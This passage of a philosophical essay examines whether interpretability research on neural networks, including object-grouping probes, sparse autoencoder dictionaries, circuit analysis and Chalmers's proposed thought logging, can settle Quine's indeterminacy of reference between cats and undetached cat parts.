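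To test whether DINOv2-Large uses the relation, Li and colleagues took the component of each patch's activations that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of the photograph. They then trained a simple classifier to outline individual objects. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. When they instead gave every patch the average component for its object, the overlap rose to 37.0 per cent. Shuffling also increased the network's error on its original training task from 0.618 to 0.675.

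These interventions suggest that the network uses the relation. However, that inference depends on the probe cleanly separating information about grouping from everything else, and the shuffling may also have scrambled other things. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks.

The researchers also made a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of a different make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe increasingly separated the cars. In later layers it began to group them, and by the last layer many pairs of patches, one from each identical car, scored close to 1. Identical patches differ only in position, so the network has to keep information about position to separate identical cars. A probe for position became noticeably less accurate at about the layer where the network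 stopped separating the identical cars.

This result matters for two of Quine's rival readings, on which "gavagai" refers to rabbithood or to the fusion of all rabbits. On either reading, two rabbits side by side are two appearances of a single thing. The last layers group identical cars in roughly that way, but the middle layers don't. A defender of the fusion reading now has to say that the middle layers respond to whether two patches show the same connected piece of the fusion of all cars. He can say that, but dividing the fusion into pieces of exactly one car each makes his reading hard to tell apart from the ordinary one.

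### Pieces that belong together

Under the rival translation in Quine's example, "is the same as" means "is part of the same rabbit as". This seems forced when a man is talking about rabbits, but it is the ordinary way to describe what Li and colleagues' probe detects. When two image patches each show part of a deer, the probe estimates whether the parts belong to the same deer, so their results are evidence for the same relation that the rival translation uses.

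The relation between patches is not identity. If *A* is *B*, then whatever is true of *A* is true of *B*, but of two related patches, one may show an antler and the other a hoof. Also, if *A* is *B* and *B* is *C*, then *A* is *C*, and the relation between patches probably breaks this rule too.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output depends on the distance between two patches of one object. In DINOv3, a later network in the same family, the average probability for the largest objects was 0.74 when the patches were up to three patches apart and 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The results fit the formula

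*P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c*

where *d* is the distance in patches, *λ* determines how quickly the probability falls and *c* is the level at which it settles. On a second collection of photographs, *λ* was about 5.5 and *c* about 0.43. So the probe may well link a dachshund's nose to its shoulder, its shoulder to its hip and its hip to its tail without linking the nose to the tail.

Singal also found that the probe wrongly linked patches of two different objects about 12 or 13 percentage points more often when the objects were of the same kind. It linked a part, such as a mug's handle, to the rest of the object as readily as it linked two patches within the whole. These results come from a preprint that covers only a few networks and layers and doesn't identify what makes the links weaken with distance.

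Someone might object that the phrase "parts of the same deer" mentions deer, so a network that computes this relation must also represent whole deer. But a network could even count animals using nothing except patches and the links between them. For each patch *i*, let *nᵢ* be the number of patches linked to it, including itself. The number of animals is then

*N = Σᵢ 1/nᵢ*

Suppose a cat covers three patches and a kitten covers two. Each of the cat's patches contributes 1/3 and each of the kitten's contributes 1/2, so the total is 2. If the network links the cat's head to its middle and its middle to its tail, but not its head to its tail, the cat contributes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 4/3, and the total is too high. This method is only an illustration, but it shows that a network could count correctly without any state that stands for a whole cat.

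### Counting stones

Researchers have begun to work out how real models count. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are surprisingly bad at it, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that the ones it tested struggled to count fewer than ten black dots. It also reports that counting depends on four kinds of attention heads, the components that carry out a transformer's attention. One kind locates things in the picture, another carries information from the picture to the text, a third combines that information into a count, and a fourth detects whether anything is there or how difficult the picture is.

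*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether the patches that show objects determine the model's answer. It used pictures of up to 49 black stones, which the model always counted correctly. A probe could read the number of stones from activations in the image-processing part of the model, but the model might still have been using something else, such as the overall texture. The paper therefore blocked the later parts of the model from using the patches for *k* of the stones. If those patches drive the count, this should reduce the answer by *k*. The paper concludes that they do.

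A model can also have better information about the number of objects than its answer shows. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, found that the accuracy of seven models depended heavily on the number, type and arrangement of the objects and on what else was in the picture. They traced the errors to the last step, where the model converts its final activations into words. Retraining only that step improved accuracy by up to 21 per cent. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that models also did better when researchers strengthened a direction for the count. Its list of common failures includes poor individuation, the failure to separate one object from the next.

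Internal evidence helps explain a wrong count. A linguist who heard a speaker say "five" in front of four rabbits would have to guess whether the speaker had miscounted or used the word to mean four. If a model answers "five", a researcher with a reliable probe can find out that its activations indicate four and that the error came later.

It is harder to say what the model is counting. The table compares some possibilities for a model that counts cats, using invented numbers of patches.

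| Picture | Cats | Separate areas of cat | Patches showing cat | Groups of overlapping 99 per cent cat parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cat close up | 1 | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| One cat far away | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| One cat behind a post | 1 | 2 | 150 | 1 |
| Two cats curled up together | 2 | 1 | 260 | 2 |

A model that answers correctly for all four pictures seems to treat each cat as a unit, since it answers "one" when the picture shows many cat parts. It is not counting areas or patches. But a follower of Quine can still read "one" as "one group of overlapping parts", as he did for speakers, because the first and last columns of numbers are identical.

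The experiment with the stones also fits both readings. Every patch that shows a stone also shows parts of it, so hiding the stone from the model hides one whole stone and one group of overlapping stone parts, and the answer should go down by one on either reading. The attention heads that combine information into a count don't settle which reading is right either, because they can be described as adding one for each stone or one for each group.

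Interventions could still rule out some versions of the rival's theory. Suppose a researcher uses pictures of stones to find the direction for the count. She then adjusts it while the model processes pictures of cats, roses or roads, and the model's answer changes by the expected amount each time. That would suggest that the model has one way of representing "two" for all these things. It would be evidence against a rival who reads "two" as "parts of two animals" for cats and needs other rules for roses and stones, but not against one who uses a single rule about overlap for everything.

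Two roads that share a long stretch were a harder case for that rival. The researcher could check whether the model counts less reliably as the shared stretch gets longer, but the model might make errors just because the picture is hard to see.

### Is anything both a rabbit and an ear?

Fodor thought that the inferences people draw could settle what "rabbit" refers to. His example about rabbits and ears belongs to a proposal he published in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). In outline, the argument is:

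1. We can identify a thinker's "and" from inferences. Someone who accepts "P and Q" accepts P and accepts Q, and someone who accepts both accepts "P and Q".
2. If a thinker accepts "A is an ear" and "A is a rabbit" about the same thing, she should also accept "A is an ear and a rabbit".
3. If both words refer to undetached parts, both are true of the tip of a rabbit's ear, so she should sometimes accept "A is an ear and a rabbit".
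4. Nobody does, so "rabbit" does not refer to undetached rabbit parts.

The argument depends on "A" referring to the same thing both times. Someone can point at a rabbit's head and correctly say "That is a rabbit and that is an ear", because she means the animal by the first "that" and the ear by the second. A follower of Quine will ask how we know when a thinker means the same thing twice.

Li and colleagues describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how language models keep track of who has which attribute. Given the sentence "Alice lives in Shanghai", a model adds a kind of tag to its activations that links "lives in Shanghai" to "Alice". Researchers can edit these tags to swap attributes between people. They could therefore check whether a model links "rabbit" and "ear" to the same subject without first translating a word for "same".

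But a tag shows only that two attributes have the same subject, not what that subject is. The rival can agree that the model assigns both living in Shanghai and being a doctor to one thing, and say that this thing is a part making up 99 per cent of Alice.

Results from image networks may even favour the rival. *Archetypal SAE* found a feature for rabbits' ears in DINOv2. Suppose the network also has a feature for rabbits, and both are active on a patch that shows the tip of an ear. If we treat each feature as a word that is true or false of whatever the patch shows, then something is both an ear and a rabbit. Someone who sides with Fodor should reply that the features mean something like "there is an ear here" and "there is a rabbit here", which can both be true in one place. That reply is reasonable, but on that reading the features don't attribute anything to a subject, so Fodor's test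 doesn't apply to them.

Ray (1997), in *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem*, uses three counterexamples to argue that the proposal cannot succeed. A rival can also avoid step 3 by using Calvo Garzón's 99 per cent parts or Williams's shifting reference.

Fodor used a similar argument against rabbit stages. A moment in the life of a rabbit is usually also a moment in the life of its ear, so he thought that "rabbit" and "ear" would both be true of the same stage. But a stage of the ear is only part of a stage of the rabbit, so no single stage has to be both, and the argument doesn't rule out that "rabbit" refers to rabbit stages.

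### Blickets and stad

Fodor's thinker already has "and", as well as some way of referring to the same thing twice. Quine thought children have to acquire both. On his account, a young child uses "Mama", "water" and "book" in much the same way, for something that keeps turning up in her experience. She learns to think of books as separate, countable things only when she learns plurals, numerals and words like "another".

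In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested this idea on two-year-olds, most of whom had little command of the grammar involved. An experimenter might show a child a wooden pyramid and call it a "blicket". She then put out a pyramid of another material and three or four pieces of wood, and asked which was the blicket. In other trials she named a substance, such as hair gel, and the child chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same substance in a different arrangement.

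Children used different kinds of similarity in the two tasks, so they were not simply extending a word to whatever looked most similar. In the second experiment, two-year-olds chose by shape and number in 89 per cent of the trials with objects but only 32 per cent of those with substances. For children about six months older, the figures were 91 and 16 per cent. This experiment used objects with simple shapes and substances in more complicated ones. The first had used complicated objects and simple piles, with almost the same results for two-year-olds, so the children were not just choosing whichever shape was most striking.

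Grammar made no significant difference to how well the children did. Half of them heard "a blicket" or "some stad", which indicates whether the word is for a countable thing, and the other half heard "my blicket" or "my stad", which doesn't. Among the two-year-olds, how well they distinguished objects from substances also had almost no correlation with how well they used the relevant grammar in their own speech.

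The children's preference for whole objects probably contributed to the earlier results, but it is too weak to explain a result of 89 per cent. In a third experiment, twelve two-year-olds saw the same choices without any new words, and the experimenter asked which they wanted to play with. They chose the whole object 65 per cent of the time.

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones had suggested that children take a new word for an object to refer to its shape. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) discusses experiments in which three-year-olds did extend such words by shape. But shape alone doesn't explain why the children did so well in the 1991 experiments, where they chose between an object with the original's shape and several pieces of its material. In an earlier study by Soja, the alternative was a single whole object made of that material, and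 children of about two and a half chose by shape only 73 per cent of the time. Soja and colleagues concluded that the pieces had made the choice easy because the children expected "blicket" to refer to a single whole object.

Children distinguish objects from substances before they know much of the grammar that Quine thought taught them the distinction. This is strong evidence against his account of how they learn it. Similarly, DINOv2 groups image patches into objects even though its training included no language.

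But the experiments don't show that "blicket" refers to blickets and not to their undetached parts. The pieces of wood on the table weren't part of any pyramid, so a child who thought that "blicket" referred to undetached blicket parts would also have rejected them and chosen the other pyramid, which did have such parts. The number of pieces doesn't separate the two readings either, since the pyramid is one blicket and also one group of overlapping blicket parts. To separate them, the experimenter would have to offer the child an undetached part of a blicket without offering a blicket.

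## Sparse autoencoders trained twice and small networks with many circuits

Quine's linguist had to decide that "gavagai" was one word before she could ask what it refers to. Another linguist, hearing the same stream of sound, might divide it into two words, "gava" and "gai". The two would then disagree about which pieces of the language need interpreting.

A researcher who asks what a cat feature stands for has made a similar decision. She, or a program she trained, divided the network's activations into features, and she assumes that the cat feature is one of them. If a second attempt on the same network gave a different list of features, she would have to ask which list to interpret. Her doubt would be about vehicles, the states that represent, and it could arise even if everyone agreed about contents.

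### One model, two dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of directions it learns. Training starts with random directions and gradually adjusts them. If a model has a single set of features and the autoencoder finds it, the starting directions should make no difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests whether they do.

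They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same activations in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so number 40 in one may correspond to number 9,000 in the other. To pair them up, Paulo and Belrose used the cosine of the angle between two directions *u* and *v*,

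*cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)*

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here is an invented example with three features in each dictionary:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

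A1 is most similar to B1, but if they are paired, A2's similarity to its partner is at most 0.20 and the total similarity is at most 1.45. The best pairing joins A1 to B2, A2 to B1 and A3 to B3, for a total of 2.00. A3 still has no real counterpart, because its similarity to B3 is only 0.30.

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has two directions. The encoder direction determines how active the feature is for a given input, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per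 cent. Even shared features can differ, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between their directions.

Training more autoencoders helped only a little in finding matches. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched features were harder to describe on average, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another dictionary was active on characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only about 0.10.

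Pythia may still have a definite set of features despite these results. Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement by the fact that the error that training reduces has many low points, and each run may settle near a different one. One of the resulting dictionaries could be the right one, but a researcher with a single dictionary can't tell whether hers is. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations rather than as a list of the features a model truly uses.

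### Making dictionaries agree

Some training choices increase the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries shared more features when they were smaller or trained for longer. Dictionaries with the older ReLU design, which penalises total feature activity, also overlapped more than those with the newer TopK design, which allows only a fixed number of active features. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier studies of GPT-2 in which small ReLU dictionaries shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Marks and colleagues forced two autoencoders to align with each other during training.

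The latest figures come from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026). They trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active features.

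| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner in both pairings | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

More data increased agreement in every column. Many features have a consistent partner but are not shared, because the best available partner may not be very similar to them. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature was for medical words and the other for mathematical expressions, code and lists.

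Yet when Ghosh and colleagues took activations rewritten by the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens and fed them back into Gemma, its predictions were nearly as good as with the dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. So two dictionaries can rewrite the same activations about equally well while sharing only 2 per cent of their features. Two linguists could likewise translate whole sentences equally well from different lists of words.

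Agreement between dictionaries is evidence about a model only if the training method didn't guarantee it. Two autoencoders that start from the same random numbers and receive the same data will normally end up identical, whatever the model is like. This may matter for the table, because in two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the features have the same number in both dictionaries, for example 1507. That would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries had also started from the same random numbers. Different starting numbers might have led to less agreement.

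Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when dictionaries will agree. As the data grow, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of them will come to have the same features as one trained on all of them, apart from their order. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Both autoencoders have the same design and the same training objective.
- The error on the training data approaches the true average error.
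- Training comes ever closer to the best dictionary for the data.
- Only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its features.

The fourth assumption is the disputed one. The theorem shows what must be true for a model to have one recoverable dictionary, but researchers need other evidence that Gemma or Pythia meets those conditions.

### Many directions in one plane

Another reply is that the dictionaries disagree less than they seem to. A surveyor can locate a town as 7 km east and 1 km north of her, or as about 5.7 km north-east and then 4.2 km south-east. The two descriptions have no direction in common, but they describe the same place.

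*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that something similar happens with the features that change from one training run to the next. The paper tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty ranged over the whole space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different starting numbers recovered the eighty almost perfectly each time, but each feature they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. The autoencoders had found the plane but represented it with different features from run to run.

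The network that adds numbers modulo 113 has planes of this kind. For each frequency, Nanda and colleagues described a cosine direction and a sine direction. Starting the wave at another point on the circle would give two other directions in the same plane and an equally good account of how the network adds. We would know the network's method whichever pair we used, so the sensible conclusion is that the vehicle is the plane.

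Ghosh and colleagues also report that unstable features in real models contribute little to reconstructing the activations or preserving predictions. If so, most of the disagreement between dictionaries concerns features that matter less. An unmatched feature with a clear description, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, is harder to explain as an arbitrary direction in a plane.

### Blue squares and Albert Einstein

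Dictionaries also differ in size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against researchers' earlier hope that a large enough dictionary would contain all of a model's true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and contains no feature made of simpler ones.

Earlier research had shown that features can split as dictionaries grow. A single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. Leask and colleagues studied such changes by inserting features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. If the smaller dictionary reconstructed the activations more accurately, the new feature had supplied missing information. If accuracy got worse, the dictionary already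 had that information and was now adding it twice. They found features of both kinds. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary with 768.

Some features in the larger dictionaries were each similar to several features in a smaller one, and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for three colours and three shapes, and describe a blue square using "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and need only "blue square". Training penalises an autoencoder for using several features at once, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

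To take combined features apart, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The new autoencoder had only 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. It described the direction for Albert Einstein with features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things and words beginning with a capital E. This is the reverse of splitting, in which narrower features replace a broad one.

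The Einstein example doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its Einstein direction from the parts in the sum. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and we can write any direction as a sum of others. An intervention would be better evidence. If a researcher removed the "scientist" part and the model stopped treating Einstein as a physicist but still treated him as German, the parts would seem to have separate roles.

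Dictionary size also affects the result of the proposed check for whether features for "part" and "undetached" are active alongside the cat feature. For a photograph of a cat's paw, a small dictionary might show one feature for paws and another for being attached, while a large one might show a single feature for attached paws, so the researcher would get different results from the same activations.

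### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to examine almost every possible explanation. This avoided the worry that sparse autoencoders may just be poor tools, and that a better one might find a single answer.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A circuit is a selection of a network's units and connections. They called a circuit perfect if it still gave all the right answers after they deleted everything else, and they found 85 perfect circuits.

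They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of simple logical steps. Even one unit may allow more than one reading. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs:

| Inputs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Yes" above 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Yes" above 1.5 | no | no | no | yes |

The unit computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one. In a reading of a whole circuit, each step has to follow from the one before, which excludes many combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of about 45,500.

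Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm first and then searching the network for it. "Exclusive or" can be computed in several ways. One can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways of matching them perfectly to its units, including some for each algorithm.

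As the networks' middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count left out circuits that used most of the network. None of these networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

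Eighty-five perfect circuits need not contradict one another. Each is a part of the network that can produce the right answers alone, and a network may have many such parts. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is how the intact network gets its answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for explanations, such as accounting for the units left out of the circuit. They doubt that preferring simple circuits would leave only one. They also consider accepting more than one explanation, as long as researchers can use them to predict and control the network.

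The choice between "or" and "and" is easier to investigate than the choice between "cat" and "undetached cat part", which give the same answer for every photograph. "Or" and "and" give different answers when one input is 0 and the other is 1, so a researcher can find out whether later units respond to the difference between activations of 0 and 1, the difference between 1 and 2, or both.

### Swapping activations between sentences

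Méloux and colleagues searched for an algorithm with a matching test that researchers also apply to language models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that without some limit on how the matching works, almost any network will pass the test for almost any algorithm.

One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm first notes whether the name that occurs twice is the first or the second of the pair, and then answers with the other name. If a model uses this algorithm, some part of its activations should record which name occurs twice. A researcher can test this as follows:

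1. She runs the model on the mango sentence, where the second name occurs twice, and on "Tom and Ann went out. Tom spoke to", where the first name does.
2. She copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds this record from the run about Tom and Ann into the run about Juana and Kristi.
3. The algorithm now has the record "first name" for the pair Juana and Kristi, so it predicts the answer "Kristi". She checks whether the model gives that answer too.

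She repeats this with many pairs of sentences, and the score is the share of swaps in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The result depends on which part she copies. She may copy particular units, or she may transform the activations first, swap some of the transformed numbers and then reverse the transformation. Suppose the transformation *φ* turns the activations *h* for the mango sentence into two lists of numbers, *p* and *q*, where *p* supposedly records which name occurs twice. If it turns the activations for the other sentence into *p*′ and *q*′, the model continues from

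*h_new = φ⁻¹(p′, q)*

When *φ* is a rotation, this swaps how far the activations extend along certain directions. Sutter and colleagues also let *φ* be another neural network, which can transform the activations in much more complicated ways.

They prove that if *φ* can be any reversible transformation, some choice of *φ* gives a perfect score. The proof assumes that the network does the task correctly and has enough units to match the steps of the algorithm. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible answer must be reachable from some activations. Finally, it must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list is endless, as it is for sentences.

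The assumption that different inputs produce different activations makes the result possible. If every sentence has its own activation pattern, *φ* can depend on exactly which sentence the model received. Someone who knows everything about the model can then design *φ* so that each swap leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. This means *φ* may compute the algorithm even when no part of the model does.

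In experiments, Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect scores for Pythia models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the scores were not evidence that they used the algorithm. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task.

Newman's objection about the teaspoons and the proof about the three cats both depend on the freedom to choose any mapping. If we allow the same freedom when mapping an algorithm onto a network, even a random network has the algorithm's structure.

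Researchers can make the test informative again by limiting the mappings. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the score for a Pythia model rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Even the flexible mapping scored poorly when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to train *φ*. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names, which is a good reason to require that a mapping also work on new examples.

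Choosing the right limit is still difficult. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a simple mapping against an accurate one, and they cite evidence that networks don't store everything along directions. One argument for directions is that the layers of a network work mainly with weighted sums of activations, so a later layer can read off the distance along a direction in one step. Information that only a separate neural network can extract may play no part in what the model does. But the model could extract some complicated information over several layers. The limit should therefore depend on what the rest of the model can do with an activation, which researchers can find out through experiments.

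### Finding vehicles in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem with less complete records. Mace points out in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that they often define vehicles of representation loosely, as neurons, electrical or chemical processes, or patterns of activity. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can identify a vehicle without first assuming what it represents.

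In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan holds that the same kind of brain state could have had a different content, or none. She thinks the brain states that carry content, called vehicles, are real, but that their contents depend partly on the interests of the scientists who describe them. She therefore treats statements about content as a useful commentary on a theory rather than part of it.

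Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't find the vehicles without this commentary. An experimenter looks for brain activity that correlates with something else, such as a feature of what an animal sees, and provisionally takes the activity to represent it. Further experiments may change her mind about the vehicle as well as the content. She may first take the vehicle to be how often one cell fires, then decide it is the timing of the firing or the activity of a whole group of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that if contents guide the search throughout, contents belong to the theory as much as vehicles do.

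Egan answered in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the features an experimenter looks for help to determine content but are not themselves content. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires when an edge is in view. The causal relation between edges and firing is part of the theory. Saying that the cell represents edges may help scientists identify the structures involved, but they can revise that description later, and it need not state an essential property of the vehicle.

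Artificial networks offer some support for each side. A researcher can't train a probe for cats until someone has labeled which photographs contain cats, as Mace and Roskies would expect. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such labels, although people choose its size and design.

But even the probe fits Egan's view better. Two researchers who disagree about whether they are looking for cats or undetached cat parts would sort the photographs identically and get the same probe, just as the two engineers got the same network. They have to sort the photographs, but they can do that without deciding which content is correct.

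Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, raises a separate difficulty for anyone who thinks vehicles are real. They have to recognise the same pattern in different systems, and it is unclear what measure of sameness to use. For example, nothing about the model made 0.7 the right cut-off for Paulo and Belrose to use, and a cut-off of 0.9 would have given fewer shared features.

### A network with one middle unit

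In a simple enough network, there is hardly any doubt about the vehicle. An image network might have only one middle unit, whose activation is close to 1 for photographs of cats and close to 0 for all others, and answer "yes" when the activation is above 0.5. The unit's activation space has only one dimension, so two dictionaries could not divide it into different directions. All information from the photograph reaches the answer through this unit, so every working circuit includes it.

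The matching test still doesn't determine what the unit stands for. One algorithm checks whether the photograph contains a cat and answers "yes" if it does. Another does the same for undetached cat parts. A researcher runs the network on a photograph of a dog and replaces the unit's activation with the one from a photograph of a cat. Both algorithms predict that the answer will change from "no" to "yes", and it does. If she copies the activation from the dog photograph into the run on the cat photograph, both predict "no". Both algorithms get a perfect score, using the same unit and no transformation.

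The same would be true of a large model if researchers solved all the problems with dictionaries and circuits. Suppose that nine autoencoders, each initialized differently, learned the same dictionary for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that only one circuit used the cat feature. The cosines between the nine cat directions would all be 1, and they would still be 1 if someone changed the label from "cat" to "undetached cat part", because the calculation doesn't use the label.

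Researchers can also agree about content while disagreeing about its vehicle. For example, two researchers may assume that the word "cat" refers to cats but disagree about which of two directions is the model's cat feature. They can turn up each direction in turn and compare the drawings the model produces, but no such comparison can show whether "cat" refers to cats or to undetached cat parts.

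## Logging an AI system's beliefs

Even a complete list of a system's active features would not show what the system believes or wants. If its features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses this example to argue that researchers should also look for propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that there is a cat in the garden. Someone who believes it, wants it to be true or gives it a probability of 0.8 has an attitude to it. The kind of attitude matters for safety, because believing there has been an earthquake is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

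People disagree about whether AI systems have minds, so Chalmers also allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have these, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

### A log for a chess program

Chalmers's main proposal is thought logging. A thought logger would be a second system that takes in the facts about a network's computations, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and lists the network's attitudes as they change. His sample log, for a program playing chess, has four entries:

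| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The program wins the game. |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win. |
| Goal | The program moves the queen to f8. |
| Action | The program moves the queen to f8. |

Credence is a degree of belief, so the program is 80 per cent sure of the judgement. An ideal log would also link each entry to the earlier entries that led to it and to the mechanisms behind it. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

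Existing methods can do small parts of this task. Researchers have edited a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that something like a belief had changed. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone reading a log that listed the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would have predicted the travel advice but not this failure.

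### Interpreting Karl

A thought logger needs a way to infer a system's attitudes from facts about it. In the 1970s, philosophers worked on the same problem for people and called it radical interpretation. Donald Davidson posed it for an interpreter who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on. A year later, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who starts with all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and wants to know what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis admitted that nobody could do this in real life. Chalmers points out that researchers come much closer with a neural network, since they can know its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

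In *Interpretivism*, Byrne describes another difference between Davidson and Lewis. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes and means. Lewis's question about Karl's beliefs was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. Quine's thesis that the facts do not determine what a word refers to is an answer to Lewis's question. If Quine was right, a thought logger with perfect access to a network could still have to choose between two logs.

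Chalmers discusses two kinds of principle that might decide which log is correct. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as those during training. Under use principles, it represents whatever the resulting processing and behaviour are directed at. For example, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers says that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. He says use works better for those, but concedes that use-based theories "often leave many indeterminacies". He therefore favours combining the two.

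Combining the information principle and the use principle helps with many concepts, but it does not help decide between cats and undetached cat parts. Recordings of the cat feature test the information principle and interventions test the use principle, and both fitted the two readings equally well.

### Bob in Peru

In *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Anna Tsvetkov doubts that researchers could produce a thought log at all, for three reasons that don't depend on a philosophical theory of content.

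Her first doubt is whether networks represent propositions or only separate concepts. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in language models that link Bob to Peru after the model reads "Bob lives in Peru". Chalmers considers these tags a promising sign that models combine concepts into propositions. Tsvetkov replies that putting the same label on two files does not merge them, and that the probe that reads the tags may be what combines the concepts.

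The model may not have to merge anything to represent a proposition, since the words of a printed sentence are separate marks and still express one. If later layers use the tags to answer questions about Bob, the tags seem to serve the same purpose as word order. But Tsvetkov notes that these representations have no part for the relation. A shared tag for Bob and Alice would not distinguish "Bob admires Alice" from "Alice admires Bob", so researchers should test models on such pairs.

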